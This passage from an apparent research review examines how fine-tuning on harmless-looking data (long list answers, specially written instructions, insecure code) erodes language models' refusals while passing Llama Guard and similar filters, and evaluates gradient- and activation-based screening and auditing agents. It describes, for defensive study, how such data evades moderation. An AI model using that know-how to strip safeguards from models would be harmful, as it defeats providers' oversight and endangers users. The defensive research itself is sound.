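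Cao and colleagues saw a comparable delay in the models that lost refusals. An eighth of the way through training, the median separation before the answer had fallen to 0.50, close to its final 0.45, but harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points. In contrast, when Qi and colleagues trained their model on dialogue summaries, most of the rise in attack success rate came in the first ten steps. The training method probably explains much of this difference, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues deliberately used small steps to get a smooth path.

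They also tested the directions by moving the original weights along them. Moving along a danger direction, without any harmless training, made all three models less safe, and larger moves made them worse. Moving along the safety direction made Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 safer. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already very safe, this worked only over a short distance.

Movement along a danger direction can weaken refusals, but it may not be what weakens them during harmless training, because the weights also move in many other directions. Training on harmful examples also teaches a model things unrelated to harm, such as the format of the answers, and harmless data that teaches the same things could move the weights the same way. A more direct test would remove the movement along the danger direction and check whether the model keeps its refusals.

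### How similar are harmless and harmful weight changes?

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it would have refused weakens its other refusals. They wrote harmless training data of this kind and compared weight changes between training runs. If they are right, the changes from their data should resemble those from harmful data more than the changes from ordinary data do.

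The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on a hundred examples of each kind, using two different harmful datasets. The written and ordinary data had the same answers and differed only in the instructions. Early in training, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare the changes in one type of weight matrix, both across the complete matrices and across the 5% of weights where the written and ordinary data had produced the most different changes. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles.

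| Pair of training runs | Complete matrices | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Written data and first harmful dataset | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary data and first harmful dataset | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Written data and second harmful dataset | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary data and second harmful dataset | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Written data and ordinary data | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| The two harmful datasets | 0.26 | 0.28 |

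The differences are in the expected direction but very small. Over the complete matrices, the written data was more similar to the two harmful datasets than ordinary data was, by 0.03 and 0.01. Among the selected weights, the gaps widened to 0.09 and 0.03 because similarity to both harmful datasets fell for the written data but fell further for the ordinary data.

Even the two harmful datasets produced changes with a similarity of only 0.26, so the written data had no single harmful change to match. The second harmful dataset's change was slightly closer to that of ordinary data than to that of the first harmful dataset, although ordinary data of this kind barely weakened refusals in Wang and colleagues' other experiments. Overall similarity to a harmful run is therefore a poor guide to how much a dataset weakens refusals. All the runs started from the same initial LoRA matrices, which may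 have made their changes more alike.

Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with their hypothesis, which is fair for a correlation from one model at one early point in training. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show whether a gap of 0.01 or 0.03 is larger than chance alone would produce. To test for a causal role, they could undo the changes in the selected weights and see whether the model starts refusing again.

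## Why does content moderation pass such data?

Content moderation passes this data because the text is harmless by the filter's standard. The damage from training on it also depends on the model, the rest of the customer's file and the training method, and a classifier such as Llama Guard receives none of these as input.

### One pair, two models

Suppose a customer uploads a training example in which an administrator asks how to make the company's own server harder to break into, and the response gives ordinary instructions. The correct moderation label is "safe". Suppose also that one aligned model would answer this request 95% of the time, while a more cautious one would refuse it 95% of the time. These percentages are invented, but the models Campbell and colleagues studied did refuse many requests of this kind.

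To compare the effect of training, we can reduce the start of the response to a choice between answering and refusing. Let $s$ be the model's score for answering minus its score for refusing, so that it answers with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. This choice contributes $-\ln p$ to the loss, and

$$\frac{d(-\ln p)}{ds} = -(1-p)$$

Training lowers the loss by raising $s$, and the size of the push is $1-p$. This is 0.05 for the first model and 0.95 for the second, more cautious model, so the same text pushes the second model towards answering 19 times as strongly as it pushes the first.

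That push need not affect harmful requests. Guan and colleagues base their outlier ranking on a standard approximation that helps to show when it would. If $z$ is a training pair and $h$ is a harmful request with a full answer, one training step on $z$ changes the loss on $h$ by roughly

$$\ell(h;\theta) - \ell(h;\theta') \approx \eta \, \langle \nabla_\theta \ell(h;\theta), \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta) \rangle$$

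When the right side is positive, the harmful answer becomes more likely. Both gradients depend on the current weights $\theta$, and the size of the effect depends on the learning rate $\eta$. The effect of $z$ also depends on the other training examples, because they change $\theta$ too. A content filter's output depends on neither $\theta$ nor $\eta$. If a pair damages one model and leaves another unharmed, a rule based only on the text gives the pair the same label in both cases, so it must be wrong about one of the models.

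The experiments described earlier show all three influences. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, 10,000 Alpaca examples did much more damage to Llama 3.1 than to Llama 3. In Guo and colleagues' runs, a hundred Alpaca examples weakened Llama 3.1's refusals under full fine-tuning but not under LoRA. Wang and colleagues' written examples did less damage when 2,000 mathematics problems were added to them.

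An example's text can still help predict the damage if the same kinds of example damage many models. For instance, the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama 2 also weakened three other models. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well a content filter's scores track the damage.

### What the classifiers flagged

According to *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), such data passes because developers designed Llama Guard, OpenAI's Moderation API and similar tools to flag clearly harmful content, not harmless examples that weaken a model's safety. The paper's comparison of ranking methods did not include a moderation filter, but other groups have tested several.

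Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard on every type of training data in their main experiment. The table compares the share of flagged examples with the mean harmfulness score of Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench after training.

| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 100.0% | 4.64 |
| Hand-written role-play data from Qi and colleagues | 5.0% | 1.00 |
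| Ordinary Alpaca | 0.6% | 1.13 |
| Top 100 from Alpaca | 0.0% | 1.59 |
| Harmless data written to weaken refusals | 0.0% | 2.82 |

Llama Guard separated the openly harmful data perfectly. Of the other four datasets, the written one did the most damage in all three models, and Llama Guard flagged nothing in it. In one model, the datasets with fewer flags did more damage across all four, but that exact order is probably chance, since it doesn't hold for the other two models.

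The two zeros don't show that the selection favours examples that look especially innocent. Llama Guard flags only 0.6% of ordinary Alpaca, so a random hundred examples would contain no flagged ones about 55% of the time.

Wang and colleagues had already filtered the written data with WildGuard, another moderation classifier, and dropped any pair whose instruction or answer failed. This removed about 8.7% of the candidates. Llama Guard then flagged 0.0% of the remaining pairs, but we don't know how many of the original candidates it would have flagged. The filter makes the test more realistic in one respect, because a customer who deliberately creates such data can also screen it with a public classifier. Wang and colleagues note that even if a pair passes the classifier, training on it isn't guaranteed to preserve safety.

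Other filters gave similar results on data that Guan and colleagues had selected from existing datasets. Llama Guard and two similar classifiers flagged none of the selected examples. Guan and colleagues also tried two widely used moderation services, OpenAI's Moderation API and the Perspective API, which scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Both gave the examples much lower scores than a standard harmful dataset. The lower scores are unsurprising, since the examples came from ordinary instruction data and Guan and colleagues had first removed openly harmful entries by keyword.

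### Moderation scores still carry some information

Llama Guard can assign very different probabilities of harm to two pairs that both pass moderation. Zhang and colleagues used this probability to rank all the examples in Alpaca and Dolly, as a baseline for their own method. They then trained three models on the thousand highest-ranked examples and, separately, on the thousand lowest-ranked. The table shows the attack success rates on DirectHarm4.

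| Model and dataset | Before training | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 43.75% | 18.75% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 82.50% | 66.75% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 40.25% | 18.75% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 40.75% | 55.25% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 44.25% | 27.50% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 80.00% | 51.00% |

In five of the six cases on DirectHarm4, the higher-scoring examples did more damage, often by a wide margin. They also did more damage in 11 of the 12 comparisons on HarmBench and HEx-PHI. The two exceptions, one on DirectHarm4 and one on HarmBench, both came from Llama 3.1 trained on Dolly. The scores therefore help predict the damage, even though hardly any of these examples would fail an ordinary moderation check.

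The results may make the ranking look somewhat better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues used the classifier Llama Guard 3 both to rank the training data and to judge the models' answers. If Llama Guard 3 gives high scores to a certain style of writing, a model trained on that style may produce answers that it also flags. Using a different judge would help rule this out.

Some of the information probably comes from borderline content. Dolly contains a few requests that are improper but not seriously harmful, such as one for help deceiving a parent, which Zhang and colleagues' method ranked as high-risk. A content classifier could plausibly give such a request a higher score. But the same method also ranked a personal reflection on parenting as high-risk, and it's hard to see how that would violate a moderation policy.

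The examples that effect-based rankings select generally stand out more for their form than their subject. Zhang and colleagues found many brainstorming tasks and open questions among the high-risk Dolly examples, while the low-risk ones were more often classification tasks or questions about a supplied passage. Li and colleagues examined the thousand highest-risk Alpaca examples for each of three models. The answers averaged 333 to 354 tokens, compared with 138 across Alpaca. Point-by-point answers made up 52% of the selection for Llama 3, 56% for Qwen2.5 and 87% for Llama 3.1, compared with 28% of the full dataset.

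A moderation policy that banned long lists would reject a great deal of useful data and still miss the very short answers that also weakened refusals. Guan and colleagues' first ranking selected mostly such answers, and the share of lists varied a lot by model.

### Why a useful ranking can be a poor test

A ranking is useful if its high-scoring examples do more damage on average than its low-scoring ones, but a pass-or-fail test also needs a threshold below which the data is reasonably safe to train on. Llama Guard's probability doesn't seem to provide such a threshold for Dolly. Training on the thousand lowest-scoring examples raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 12.75% to 66.75%. A provider that accepted only those examples would reject more than nine-tenths of the dataset, and the resulting model would still answer two-thirds of the harmful requests.

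In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the lowest-scoring Dolly examples did more damage than a random thousand, which gave ASRs between 21.50% and 37.00%. I wouldn't rely on this comparison, because their random baselines on HEx-PHI are identical for Alpaca and Dolly in all three models, which looks like a copying error. Li and colleagues, who used the same three models, test and judge, got between 50.50% and 55.25% from a random thousand Dolly examples. Compared with those figures, the lowest-scoring examples seem about as damaging as random ones, or slightly more damaging for Llama 3, so a low score gave no protection under either baseline.

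The results for Alpaca are better. The lowest-scoring thousand examples raised Llama 3's ASR by only 6 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by about 8, although Qwen2.5's rose by 18. A provider might reasonably use the score to decide which Alpaca-like files to examine first, but would have much less reason to promise a customer that a low-scoring file is safe.

Individual examples may also be the wrong thing to classify. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance to the cumulative effect of the whole dataset, with some examples contributing more than others. If a thousand examples each contribute a little, a file can do substantial damage even though no single example deserves rejection.

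### Would stricter review be enough?

The simplest way for a provider to make content review stricter is to reject any file in which Llama Guard flags even one example. At the rate Wang and colleagues measured, a random thousand examples from cleaned Alpaca would contain about six flagged ones, with about a 0.2% chance of containing none. The rule would therefore reject almost every such file, yet it would accept both the selected hundred and the written data. Lowering the probability threshold would reject still more ordinary files, and the Dolly results suggest that the remaining data could do nearly as much damage.

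A stricter threshold could also remove data that protects the model, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, or *FalseReject*'s alarming-sounding requests paired with careful answers.

A stronger judge would make fewer mistakes about whether a text is harmful, which matters for disguised content and subtle requests. But even a perfect judge of content should pass an ordinary list or a correct mathematics solution. To catch such data, the provider would have to give the judge another task, such as predicting whether training on the file will weaken refusals. The judge would need information about the model to do that well, and the check would no longer be content moderation in the usual sense.

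Reviewing the whole file is the most promising of these options because it can reveal patterns that no single pair shows. A reviewer might notice that almost every request sounds alarming, or that the instructions are strangely worded. Some of the instructions that Wang and colleagues published are awkward, and a few fit their answers poorly, but the researchers didn't test whether a human or model reviewer would become suspicious. An honest hospital or security company could also have a file full of alarming requests, so this pattern alone would be a weak reason to reject a file.

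Reading a sample of the file may not reveal the problem. Guan and colleagues found that outliers raised the harmfulness score even when they made up about 1% of a file of ordinary Dolly data. A reviewer who read fifty random pairs would see no outliers about 60% of the time, and would have little reason to object to one they did see.

### An AI reviewer of training files

The best evidence on stronger review comes from Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 tools for investigating a fine-tuning job and asked it to score the job's risk from 0 to 10. They ran twenty separate audits on each of eight attacks that basic content moderation had missed and each of five ordinary jobs.

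When the auditor could read only the training examples, it detected 23.1% of the attacks at a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of audits of ordinary jobs, and 43.1% at a threshold that gave them in 5%. This is much better than a filter that misses every attack, but it isn't good enough for automatic rejection. If one job in a thousand were an attack, the provider would get about 43 false alarms for every attack it caught at the stricter threshold, and about 116 at the looser one.

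Summaries of the whole file helped the auditor detect more attacks. When it could read individual examples and query the original and fine-tuned models, it detected 20.3% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Egler and colleagues added the summaries, detection rose to 43.7%. The best result at that false-alarm rate was 56.2%, with a larger set of tools that included tests of the trained model.

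These rates don't measure how well the auditor would detect the harmless data discussed here. Several of the attacks hid harmful material in the file or included a small share of openly bad examples, so a careful reader could find evidence of the attack. The false-alarm rates are also rough because they come from a hundred audits of only five jobs, so 1% is a single audit.

Another problem is how false alarms are defined. One of the five ordinary jobs used Alpaca, which can weaken refusals without any bad intent. If the auditor noticed this and gave the job a high risk score, Egler and colleagues counted it as a false alarm. They acknowledge that some of the false alarms reflect real, unintended weaknesses in the ordinary models, and that subtle damage from harmless data is still hard to detect. A provider would first have to decide whether it wants to find malicious customers or weakened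 models, because a customer who uploads Alpaca in good faith can still end up with a weakened model.

### What moderation still stops

Content moderation is still worthwhile against openly harmful uploads, which are easy to assemble and do the most damage to newer models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, openly harmful data weakened all three models much more than the harmless-looking written data did. If a filter blocks openly harmful data, a customer trying to weaken a model's refusals has to use less effective data. They also have to do more work, because Wang and colleagues had to tailor their data to each model. The benefit is smaller for Llama-2-7B-Chat, on which harmless examples selected by Guan and colleagues did about as much damage as harmful ones.

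How the provider responds to a flag also matters. The three classifiers that Guan and colleagues tested each missed between five and nine of a hundred openly harmful examples. If the provider deleted only the flagged examples, the missed ones would stay in the file, and Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with just ten harmful examples. Rejecting the whole job, as Microsoft did, keeps the missed examples out of training too.

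Moderation helps less when the customer means no harm. It can catch a few bad examples included by mistake, but passing the check is no evidence that the fine-tuned model will still refuse harmful requests. A provider that reports the result simply as "safe" could mislead the customer into skipping the tests that would reveal weakened refusals.

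## What can screening for an example's effect on the model achieve?

Effect-based screening estimates how training on an example would change a particular model. It can pick out much of the harmless-looking data that weakens refusals, and a model trained without that data complies with fewer harmful requests than one trained on the whole file. In the published tests, though, removing the worst fifth of a dataset often left the model much less safe than it was before fine-tuning. Most versions of this screening need the model's gradients or internal activity, which the provider has.

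### How the scores work

The gradient ranking from He and colleagues compares each example with harmful requests that are paired once with full answers and once with refusals. The score is

$$s(z) = \langle g(z), \, \bar{g}_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z), \, \bar{g}_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

where $g(z)$ is the gradient of training example $z$, scaled to a length of 1, and the other two terms are the average gradients of the harmful answers and of the refusals. By the approximation in the previous section, a high score predicts that training on $z$ will make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals.

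A two-dimensional example shows what the subtraction does, though real gradients have billions of dimensions, one for each weight. Suppose the average gradient is (1, 0) for the harmful answers and (0, 1) for the refusals.

| Training example | Similarity to harmful answers | Similarity to refusals | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with gradient (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, with gradient (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |

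After the subtraction, B scores 1.4 and A scores 0.2, even though A looks riskier when judged only by its similarity to harmful answers. Training on A would make refusals more likely by nearly as much as it would make harmful answers more likely, whereas training on B would make refusals less likely. A gradient of length 1 can score at most about 1.41 here, so B is close to the worst case.

Without refusals as references, He and colleagues' ranking put examples in the wrong order on Alpaca as well as Dolly. The hundred highest-scoring Alpaca examples produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 46.6%, and the hundred lowest-scoring produced 53.1%. Subtracting similarity to the refusals corrected the order. Similarity to the harmful gradients was tiny, at 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K problems and about −0.04 for random examples, so the ranking depends on small differences between gradients that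 are all nearly at right angles to the harmful ones.

The outlier check from Guan and colleagues, which needs no reference examples, uses self-influence, the squared length of an example's own gradient:

$$\text{Self-Inf}(z) = \langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta), \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta) \rangle$$

This is roughly proportional to how much one training step on an example lowers the loss on that same example. It ignores direction, so A and B above would both score 1. A provider that relies on it has to assume the examples that change the model most also tend to make it worse.

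Raw self-influence also favours very short answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues traced this to two places where the loss is usually high: the first token of an answer, and the end of an answer that stops sooner than the model predicts. A long answer averages these peaks over many tokens, while a four-token answer can't. Short answers aren't always dangerous, however. Qwen3 8B had an ASR of only 1.82% after training on a thousand Dolly examples whose answers averaged three tokens. Guan and colleagues correct for the bias by adding a term for the number of tokens in the answer $a$:

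$$\log(\text{Self-Inf}(z)+1) + \log(\text{len}(a)+1)$$

The correction works by rewarding length, so a high score can partly just mean a long answer.

DataShield, the method from Zhang and colleagues, uses internal activity instead of gradients. Each training example gets a compliance shift score, based on the compliance direction, which points from refusals towards harmful answers:

$$\text{CSS}(x) = \left( h(x, y') - h(x, y) \right) \cdot \hat{v}$$

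Here $y'$ is the answer in the customer's file, $y$ is the answer the model would have given on its own, $h$ is the average activity over an answer's tokens at one layer, and $\hat{v}$ is the compliance direction scaled to length 1. The score is near zero when the model would have answered in much the same way, and high when the customer's answer lies much further along the compliance direction than the model's own.

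Generating the model's own answer to every instruction is slow, so Zhang and colleagues use the model's activity at the last token of the prompt instead. To check this shortcut, they compared average scores with GPT-4's compliance ratings for groups of answers from seven datasets, and found correlations above 0.9 in all three models. Those groups included outright refusals and eager acceptances, which are easy to tell apart, so the check is less informative about ordinary training examples, nearly all of which contain compliant answers.

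Wang, Zhang and colleagues score examples by the weight changes they call for. Their method, Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation (SQSD), uses the danger and safety directions from their study of weight drift, which point towards a harmfully trained copy of the model and a safety-trained one. For each weight matrix $m$, it calculates the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step on the example would make, and adds up the differences between the two projections:

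$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left[ \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert}, \hat{V}_{\text{danger},m} \right\rangle - \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert}, \hat{V}_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle \right]$$

Dividing by the length of $\Delta W_m(z)$ keeps short answers from dominating. Without that division, and for small changes, the difference between the two projections is approximately

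$$\eta \left[ \ell(z;\theta_{\text{safety}}) - \ell(z;\theta_{\text{danger}}) \right]$$

An example scores high when the harmfully trained model assigns the example's answer a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. The approximation is loose because thousands of training steps separate those two models from the original.

### Do high scores identify damaging data?

Nobody can tell by reading a harmless-looking example whether it will weaken a model's refusals, so researchers test a screening score by training models on groups of examples and measuring the results. Zhang and colleagues used DataShield to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly. They trained three models on the thousand highest-scoring examples and, separately, on the thousand lowest-scoring. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4.

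| Model and dataset | Before training | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 63.75% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 91.00% | 2.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 47.00% | 0.75% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 84.75% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 45.50% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 83.50% | 10.20% |

The score separates the two groups very well. In five of the six cases, the bottom thousand examples made the model safer than before. Llama Guard's ranking gave no such protection on Dolly.

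The bottom groups may look better than they are, because these tests wouldn't reveal over-refusal. Any refusals in the training data should rank near the bottom, since they lie far towards the refusing end of the compliance direction. Alpaca and Dolly contained such refusals, which He and colleagues filtered out, so some of the bottom thousand examples here may have worked as safety training.

Li and colleagues' layer-aware filter can work as well as DataShield. It compares the model's internal activity on an example with safe and harmful references. Fine-tuning on the thousand Alpaca examples it ranked lowest produced attack success rates (ASRs) of 0.00% to 1.25%. The filter was less reliable on Dolly, where ASRs were 5.50% to 19.25%.

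A score that separates the extremes may still be wrong about the examples in between, which will make up most of a customer's file. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained separate models on five groups of a thousand examples, spaced from the highest scores to the lowest. The table shows the ASR of Qwen3 8B on CategoricalHarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions, after training on groups from Dolly.

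| Score | Highest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| Li and colleagues' filter | 84.18% | 70.91% | 12.73% | 18.91% | 1.09% |
| Self-influence, corrected for length | 48.36% | 34.73% | 7.27% | 36.36% | 20.91% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.45% | 28.91% | 38.73% | 22.36% | 15.64% |
| Reward model | 59.82% | 14.91% | 4.55% | 13.82% | 5.45% |

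Only SQSD put all five groups in the right order here. It did so in 10 of 12 cases across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. Gradient similarity did badly here but ordered the same dataset correctly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 56.55% down to 16.91%. Corrected self-influence never got the order right and nearly reversed it for Qwen3 on Alpaca, with 2.91% for the highest group and 25.82% for the lowest.

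The reward model in the last row rates only the safety of the text, without using any information about the model that the provider will train. The gap between its highest and lowest groups still averaged 43.76 percentage points across the six combinations of model and dataset, compared with 49.86 for SQSD. SQSD's result varied with the harmful dataset used to compute the danger direction. One dataset gave an average gap of about 55 points and the other about 44, barely more than the reward model. For finding the extremes, computing gradients may gain a provider little unless it chooses its harmful data well.

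SQSD's results probably overstate somewhat how well it would work in practice, for another reason. The score works well only if the example's gradient comes from a version of the model whose safety is sensitive to small changes. With an insensitive version, the highest-scoring group's ASR fell from 71.27% to 38.36%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for sensitive versions by running trial fine-tuning jobs. They usually used the most sensitive one, but sometimes switched to the third or fourth most sensitive when the first one's scores didn't consistently predict the damage. A provider screening a new customer's file can't choose a version that way, because it doesn't yet know what damage the file would do.

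The order of the groups can also depend on the test. On AdvBench, the middle group from Alpaca gave Qwen3 an ASR of 75.96%, higher than the 70.00% for the highest group, although SQSD had ordered these two correctly on CategoricalHarmfulQA.

### Removing a fifth of the data

A customer won't accept a model trained on only the safest thousand examples, so the more practical test is to remove the riskiest part of a file and keep the rest. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 random examples from each dataset, removed the 20% with the highest DataShield scores and trained on the remaining 8,000. The results are again from DirectHarm4.

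| Model and dataset | Before training | Trained on all 10,000 | Trained after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

Removal helped every time. Excluding the last row, whose unfiltered figure looks like a copying error, removal prevented between 29% and 86% of the rise in ASR. The 86% comes from Llama 3 on Alpaca, where the ASR rose little even without removal. The 29% comes from Llama 3 on Dolly, where removal cut the ASR from 79.00% to 60.00%, still far above the original 12.75%.

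Zhang and colleagues didn't try removing a random fifth of the data, so part of the improvement could come from training on less data. Their comparisons suggest this effect is small. When they removed a fifth chosen by GradSafe, a gradient method for detecting harmful prompts, the ASR of Llama 3 on Dolly fell only to 74.25%. Li and colleagues' filter lowered it to 62.50%, nearly matching DataShield.

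The lowest-scoring thousand Dolly examples left Llama 3 with an ASR of 2.00%, while the lowest-scoring four-fifths of a sample left it with 60.00%, but the second file had eight times as many examples, most of them from the middle of the ranking. SQSD's five groups also show that examples below the top fifth do damage. For Llama 3.1 on Dolly, the second group produced an ASR of 57.27% and the middle group 37.45%.

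### Filtering a million examples

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,343 examples. They calculated a compressed gradient for each example, using only the last four blocks of layers in a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B. This took about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. They compared these gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe responses, removed the 20% of examples that were most similar, and published the rest as SafeTulu.

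They then trained four models on the full SafeTulu dataset and on several versions with 20% removed. One version was filtered using ratings from a judge model, Qwen3 8B, which had scored the safety of each example's content from 0 to 5. They tested safety with GCG, a jailbreak that appends a string of characters to each harmful request and optimizes the string to make the model more likely to comply. The table gives mean ASRs over three training runs.

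| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Judge model | Gradients and safe references | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

For the three small models, SafeTulu lowered the ASR by 7 to 11 percentage points, while the judge's version made almost no difference. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is less clear, because even random removal lowered its ASR by two points and the judge's version by three. On ActorBreaker, a jailbreak that builds from innocent questions to a harmful one over several turns, SafeTulu had the lowest ASR for all four models, though the reductions were only 3 to 7 points.

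These figures can't be compared directly with Zhang and colleagues' because jailbreaks are harder to resist than plain requests, and the baseline here is a model trained on all of Tulu 3 instead of the model before training. These results show that the filtered data was better than the full data, but not how much of the original safety remained.

The comparison with the judge also slightly overstates the gap, at least for Llama 3.2 1B, the only model on which Reddy and colleagues varied how much data they removed.

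| Share removed | Judge model | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The judge did best when it removed 10% of the data, and at that level the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. At 20%, the judge was already removing data that the model was better off keeping. The gradient ranking started doing so at a higher percentage, and by 40% its benefit had disappeared. A provider therefore can't make up for an imperfect score by removing more data.

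The models became safer with little loss of capability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on GSM8K after training on SafeTulu and 68.5% after training on the full dataset. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, it scored 31.6% with SafeTulu and 29.3% with the full dataset. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 58.1% on GSM8K with SafeTulu and 52.6% with the full dataset, though its full-dataset score varied widely between runs. The three small models did no better than roughly chance on medical questions with any version of the data, so that test could hardly have revealed a loss. The rate of over-refusal changed by less than four points in every model and fell in three of the four, so the models probably didn't become safer just by refusing more.

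### Reference examples

Every score here except self-influence depends on the choice of harmful references. He et al. needed only ten harmful requests, but their results changed when they switched from requests about illegal activities to ones about hate speech. SQSD's results changed with the harmful dataset used to define the danger direction. Reddy et al. used a single set of unsafe responses and acknowledge that they didn't try others.

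SafeTulu's ranking also has no safe references, so it could make the same mistake as in the two-dimensional example, and there is some sign that it does. It removed 20% of Tulu 3 overall but 39% and 41% of two subsets that contain harmful requests for safety training. One removed example that Reddy and colleagues print is a plain refusal of an illegal request. A refusal's gradient may resemble those of unsafe responses partly because the requests are similar, even though the model should learn that refusal.

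Safe references didn't solve the problem in their experiment, since the version that used them (the fifth column of the GCG table) was less effective than SafeTulu. But those references were safe responses from a public dataset, which weren't necessarily refusals. Guan and colleagues found that mixing neutral safe answers into training data gave less protection than mixing in refusals, and such answers may also make weaker references.

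A provider could instead collect references from its own models' failures. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, tried this with openly unsafe data, hiding 65 or 97 unsafe examples among more than 41,000 harmless ones. A model's long harmful answers were poor references because most of the words in them are ordinary and obscure the signal from the harmful part. Pan and colleagues got better results when Llama Guard picked out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, people checked them, and the verified ones served as references for finding the rest.

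That solution doesn't work for harmless-looking data. Neither Llama Guard nor a human reader can confirm the first few damaging examples, because their text contains nothing harmful. The provider has to use openly harmful examples as references and hope that the damaging harmless-looking ones produce similar gradients.

### Scores from another model, or from the wrong moment

Scores computed with one model are often useful for another, which could save a provider a lot of work. Reddy and colleagues' rankings came from a model with 0.6 billion weights and still helped one with 8 billion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly with Qwen3 8B and used the ranking to train larger Qwen models. On the 14B model, the ASR was 55.09% for the highest group and 7.09% for the lowest. On the 32B model, it was 28.91% and 2.00%.

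Scores computed with one model predict the order of risk for another model better than they predict the level. Qwen's scores ranked the five groups of Dolly examples in the right order for Llama 3.1 8B, but even the lowest-ranked group produced an attack success rate of 28.00%, compared with 4.73% for the lowest group under Llama's own scores. Another model's scores can help a provider decide what to examine first, but they are a poor basis for declaring a file safe.

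Insecure code is a harder case. Models trained to write code with security flaws sometimes begin to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and measured how similar each example's gradient was to those of the harmful answers. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, for which guessing would give 0.5.

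| Model used for the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

With the trained Mistral model, the score separated the two kinds of code quite well, but with the original model it did slightly worse than guessing. A provider that screens uploads has only the original model, so the score would not have helped it screen this code before training. After training, the score could still help trace a failure to the data that caused it. Even then, the harmful answers used as references have to suit the model. When Reddy and colleagues had the trained Qwen model compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers instead of Qwen's own, the AUC fell to 0.247, meaning that the score usually ranked the secure code as more dangerous.

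Insecure code isn't strictly harmless data, since a good code reviewer would find flaws in it. The damage is also less direct than in the SafeTulu experiment, where gradients from an untouched model did work. Reddy and colleagues think this indirectness may explain why the results differ.

### Examples that act together

These scores assess one example at a time, using one fixed version of the model, but training uses many examples in sequence, and each step changes the weights used to compute the next gradient.

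Even without that complication, small scores can add up. If every step were small and the gradients stayed the same, a file with a thousand copies of example A, which scored 0.2, would total 200, while a file with ten copies of example B, which scored 1.4, would total 14. A rule that rejects any example scoring above 1 would stop the second file and pass the first. A provider could add up the scores instead, but then large files would look dangerous just because of their size.

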